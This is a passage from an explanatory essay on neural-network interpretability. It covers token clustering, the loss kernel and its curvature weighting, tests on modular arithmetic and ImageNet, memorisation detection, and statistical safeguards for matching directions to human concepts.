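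They found 510 clusters. The model separated asterisks used for multiplication from those used for formatting, and grouped "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. The cluster sizes show the advantage of dropping the ranking. One cluster, for prepositions, contained 7,071 tokens, while another, for dashes between phrases, contained 60, or 1 in 13,000. About half of the clusters matched features from sparse autoencoders trained on a larger Pythia model. The clusters remained distinct in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, although clustering those models directly produced fewer groups.

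### The loss kernel

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, also compare inputs by perturbing the parameters. They sample many parameter settings near the trained ones w*, with probability proportional to

exp(−βL(w)) × exp(−γ‖w − w*‖²/2).

The first factor favours parameter settings with a low total loss L, and the second keeps them close to w*. At each setting, the researchers record the loss on every input. The loss kernel's entry for two inputs is the covariance of their losses across the settings. A high value means that the same parameter changes tend to raise or lower both losses together. Dividing the covariance by the two losses' standard deviations gives their correlation, which doesn't depend on how sensitive each loss is to parameter changes.

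For small changes, the covariance is approximately a dot product of the two inputs' loss gradients, with each direction weighted by how far the parameters move along it. Near a minimum, the variance along a direction with curvature λ is about 1/(βλ + γ), so steep directions get less weight. If the loss gradients vary in proportion to the curvature, a direction contributes λ/(βλ + γ). With β = γ = 1, directions with curvatures of 1,000 and 1 contribute 0.999 and 0.5, so a thousandfold difference in curvature becomes a twofold difference in contribution. With β = 1 and γ = 1,000, they contribute 0.5 and 0.001, and the steep direction dominates. The kernel therefore reduces the influence of the curvature ranking only if γ is small enough.

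Adam and colleagues first tested the kernel on a transformer trained to add and divide numbers modulo 97. If the two tasks used separate weights, the covariance between them should be zero, because the losses would depend on parameters that vary independently. The measured covariances between tasks were close to zero, and a map of the kernel showed addition and division as separate clusters. A small third cluster contained divisions of zero, where the answer is always zero. The test was fairly easy because each task had its own input tokens, which makes the network more likely to process the tasks separately.

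They then ran Inception-v1, an image classifier, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. ImageNet's classes come from the WordNet hierarchy, so they could check whether images that were similar under the kernel also belonged to related categories. For each image, they took the 30 most similar images from other classes. These shared a WordNet category with it more often than chance, especially for specific categories. During training, the kernel began to separate animals from objects by step 710, and dogs had formed a cluster by step 1,388. These groupings match human categories better than the early statistics would suggest, though animals and objects also differ in colour and background.

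An image's neighbours tended to share its colours when γ was low and its category when γ was high. In the approximation above, a high γ gives steep directions more influence, and the steepest directions in classifiers mostly reflect differences between classes. This could explain why categories became more prominent, but a low γ also lets the parameters move further from the trained network, where the approximation may fail. Colour and category are both recognisable properties, and which one the method finds in the same network depends on γ.

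The kernel also detected memorisation. When Adam and colleagues gave 1,000 training images the wrong labels, those images formed their own cluster, and their losses varied about twice as much as those of other images. This supports Merullo and colleagues' account, in which a memorised example is very sensitive to certain parameter changes but hardly affects the average. Curvature is less informative about individual images in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), which measures it with respect to the input instead of the parameters. The paper finds that curvature marks the point where an image generator starts to memorise but doesn't show how often the generator copies a particular image.

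### How to test a match with a concept

Interpretability methods can find apparent concepts in networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study that scanned a dead salmon's brain and, without correcting for the number of comparisons, found activity that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper repeats the mistake with a language model whose weights are random. Several principal components of the model's activations correlated, at the 5% significance level, with whether film reviews were positive.

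Fixing the labels in advance limits this problem. Someone who compares 25 directions with 100 possible labels makes 2,500 comparisons, and about 125 would pass a 5% test by chance. Someone who reads a cluster and then names it chooses from even more possible labels, most of which nobody writes down. The investigator should also choose the best direction for each label on one set of inputs and score it on another. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) also recommends using separate data to produce and evaluate an explanation.

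The score itself can mislead. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

| Proposed label | Share of active images that fit the label | Share of images with the label that are active | Overlap divided by union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
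| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If we look only at the images that activate the neuron, "animal" seems as good a label as "pet", so a test should cover the whole range of activations, not just the highest. Of the 18 scores examined, only five reliably penalised labels that were too broad or too narrow.

AUROC, which Lin used for Gemma, failed. It can be high for a rare concept even when most of the inputs a direction selects don't contain that concept. Suppose 1% of 100,000 inputs contain the concept, and a threshold on the direction selects 95% of those inputs and 5% of the others. That is 950 inputs with the concept and 4,950 without it, so only 16% of the selected inputs contain the concept, but the AUROC would typically be 0.95 or higher. This matters less for common labels such as nouns.

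A baseline should have the same access to the network's output as the method it is compared with. Adam and colleagues could recover every image's label from an untrained network, because small changes to the final weights affect all images with the same label in similar ways. They therefore excluded images with the same label from each image's neighbours. The same effect could help the kernel find grammatical labels for Gemma's next word. A fairer comparison would include PCA on the output gradients, the probabilities Gemma assigns to nouns or verbs, and the kernel of an untrained copy.

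Random baselines can do surprisingly well. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed either the directions or the activation patterns of sparse autoencoders to random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Prediction is not Explanation* (2025) assigned random properties to words and found that a language model's word vectors could still predict them to some degree. Even a fairly high score therefore needs to be compared with a suitable control.

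Interventions can show whether the network uses a concept or merely contains information about it, but Lin's work on Gemma didn't include any. Interventions need controls too, because in Korznikov and colleagues' tests, random baselines scored 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour and trained autoencoders scored 0.72. A failed intervention doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the concept, since another part of the network may compensate.

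### Features that people haven't named

A supporter of the spectral view can reject the demand for human concepts on the grounds that a feature is something the network uses, and training does not limit the network to things people have words for. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people will need new words to understand the concepts of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, because human players developed terms such as "fork" and "pin" by playing and discussing games together. The useful but non-robust features that Tsilivis and Kempe found in image kernels could be of this kind, since they predict the label but look like noise to people.

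This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses an eigenvector because it has no obvious name, but one could also use it to excuse any meaningless result. A strong effect on the output can't settle whether an eigenvector is meaningful, because a large eigenvalue already guarantees that moving the parameters along that direction changes the outputs a lot. Moving them along an arbitrary mixture of two leading eigenvectors does too.

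Stability would be better evidence for an unfamiliar feature. The feature should reappear when one computes the kernel from new data or rescales neurons without changing the network's function. It should also be absent from an untrained network, unless the architecture alone produces it. Finding it in networks that were trained from other seeds and behave the same way would strengthen the case, but its absence from them wouldn't rule it out, since networks can solve the same task in different ways.

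An investigator should also be able to use the feature's values on one set of inputs to predict, before changing the feature, which outputs will change on another set. The investigator could compare these predictions with ones made from random mixtures of directions that have similar eigenvalues. If the mixtures predict the changes equally well, the investigator has found an important subspace but has no reason to single out the feature's direction.

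People could also try to learn the feature by studying examples with high, middling and low values, then estimating its value on new inputs. If they improved with practice, the feature would be a concept that lacked a name. If they didn't, it could still be real, since people may be unable to see some patterns in pixels, but the evidence for it would have to come from the other tests.
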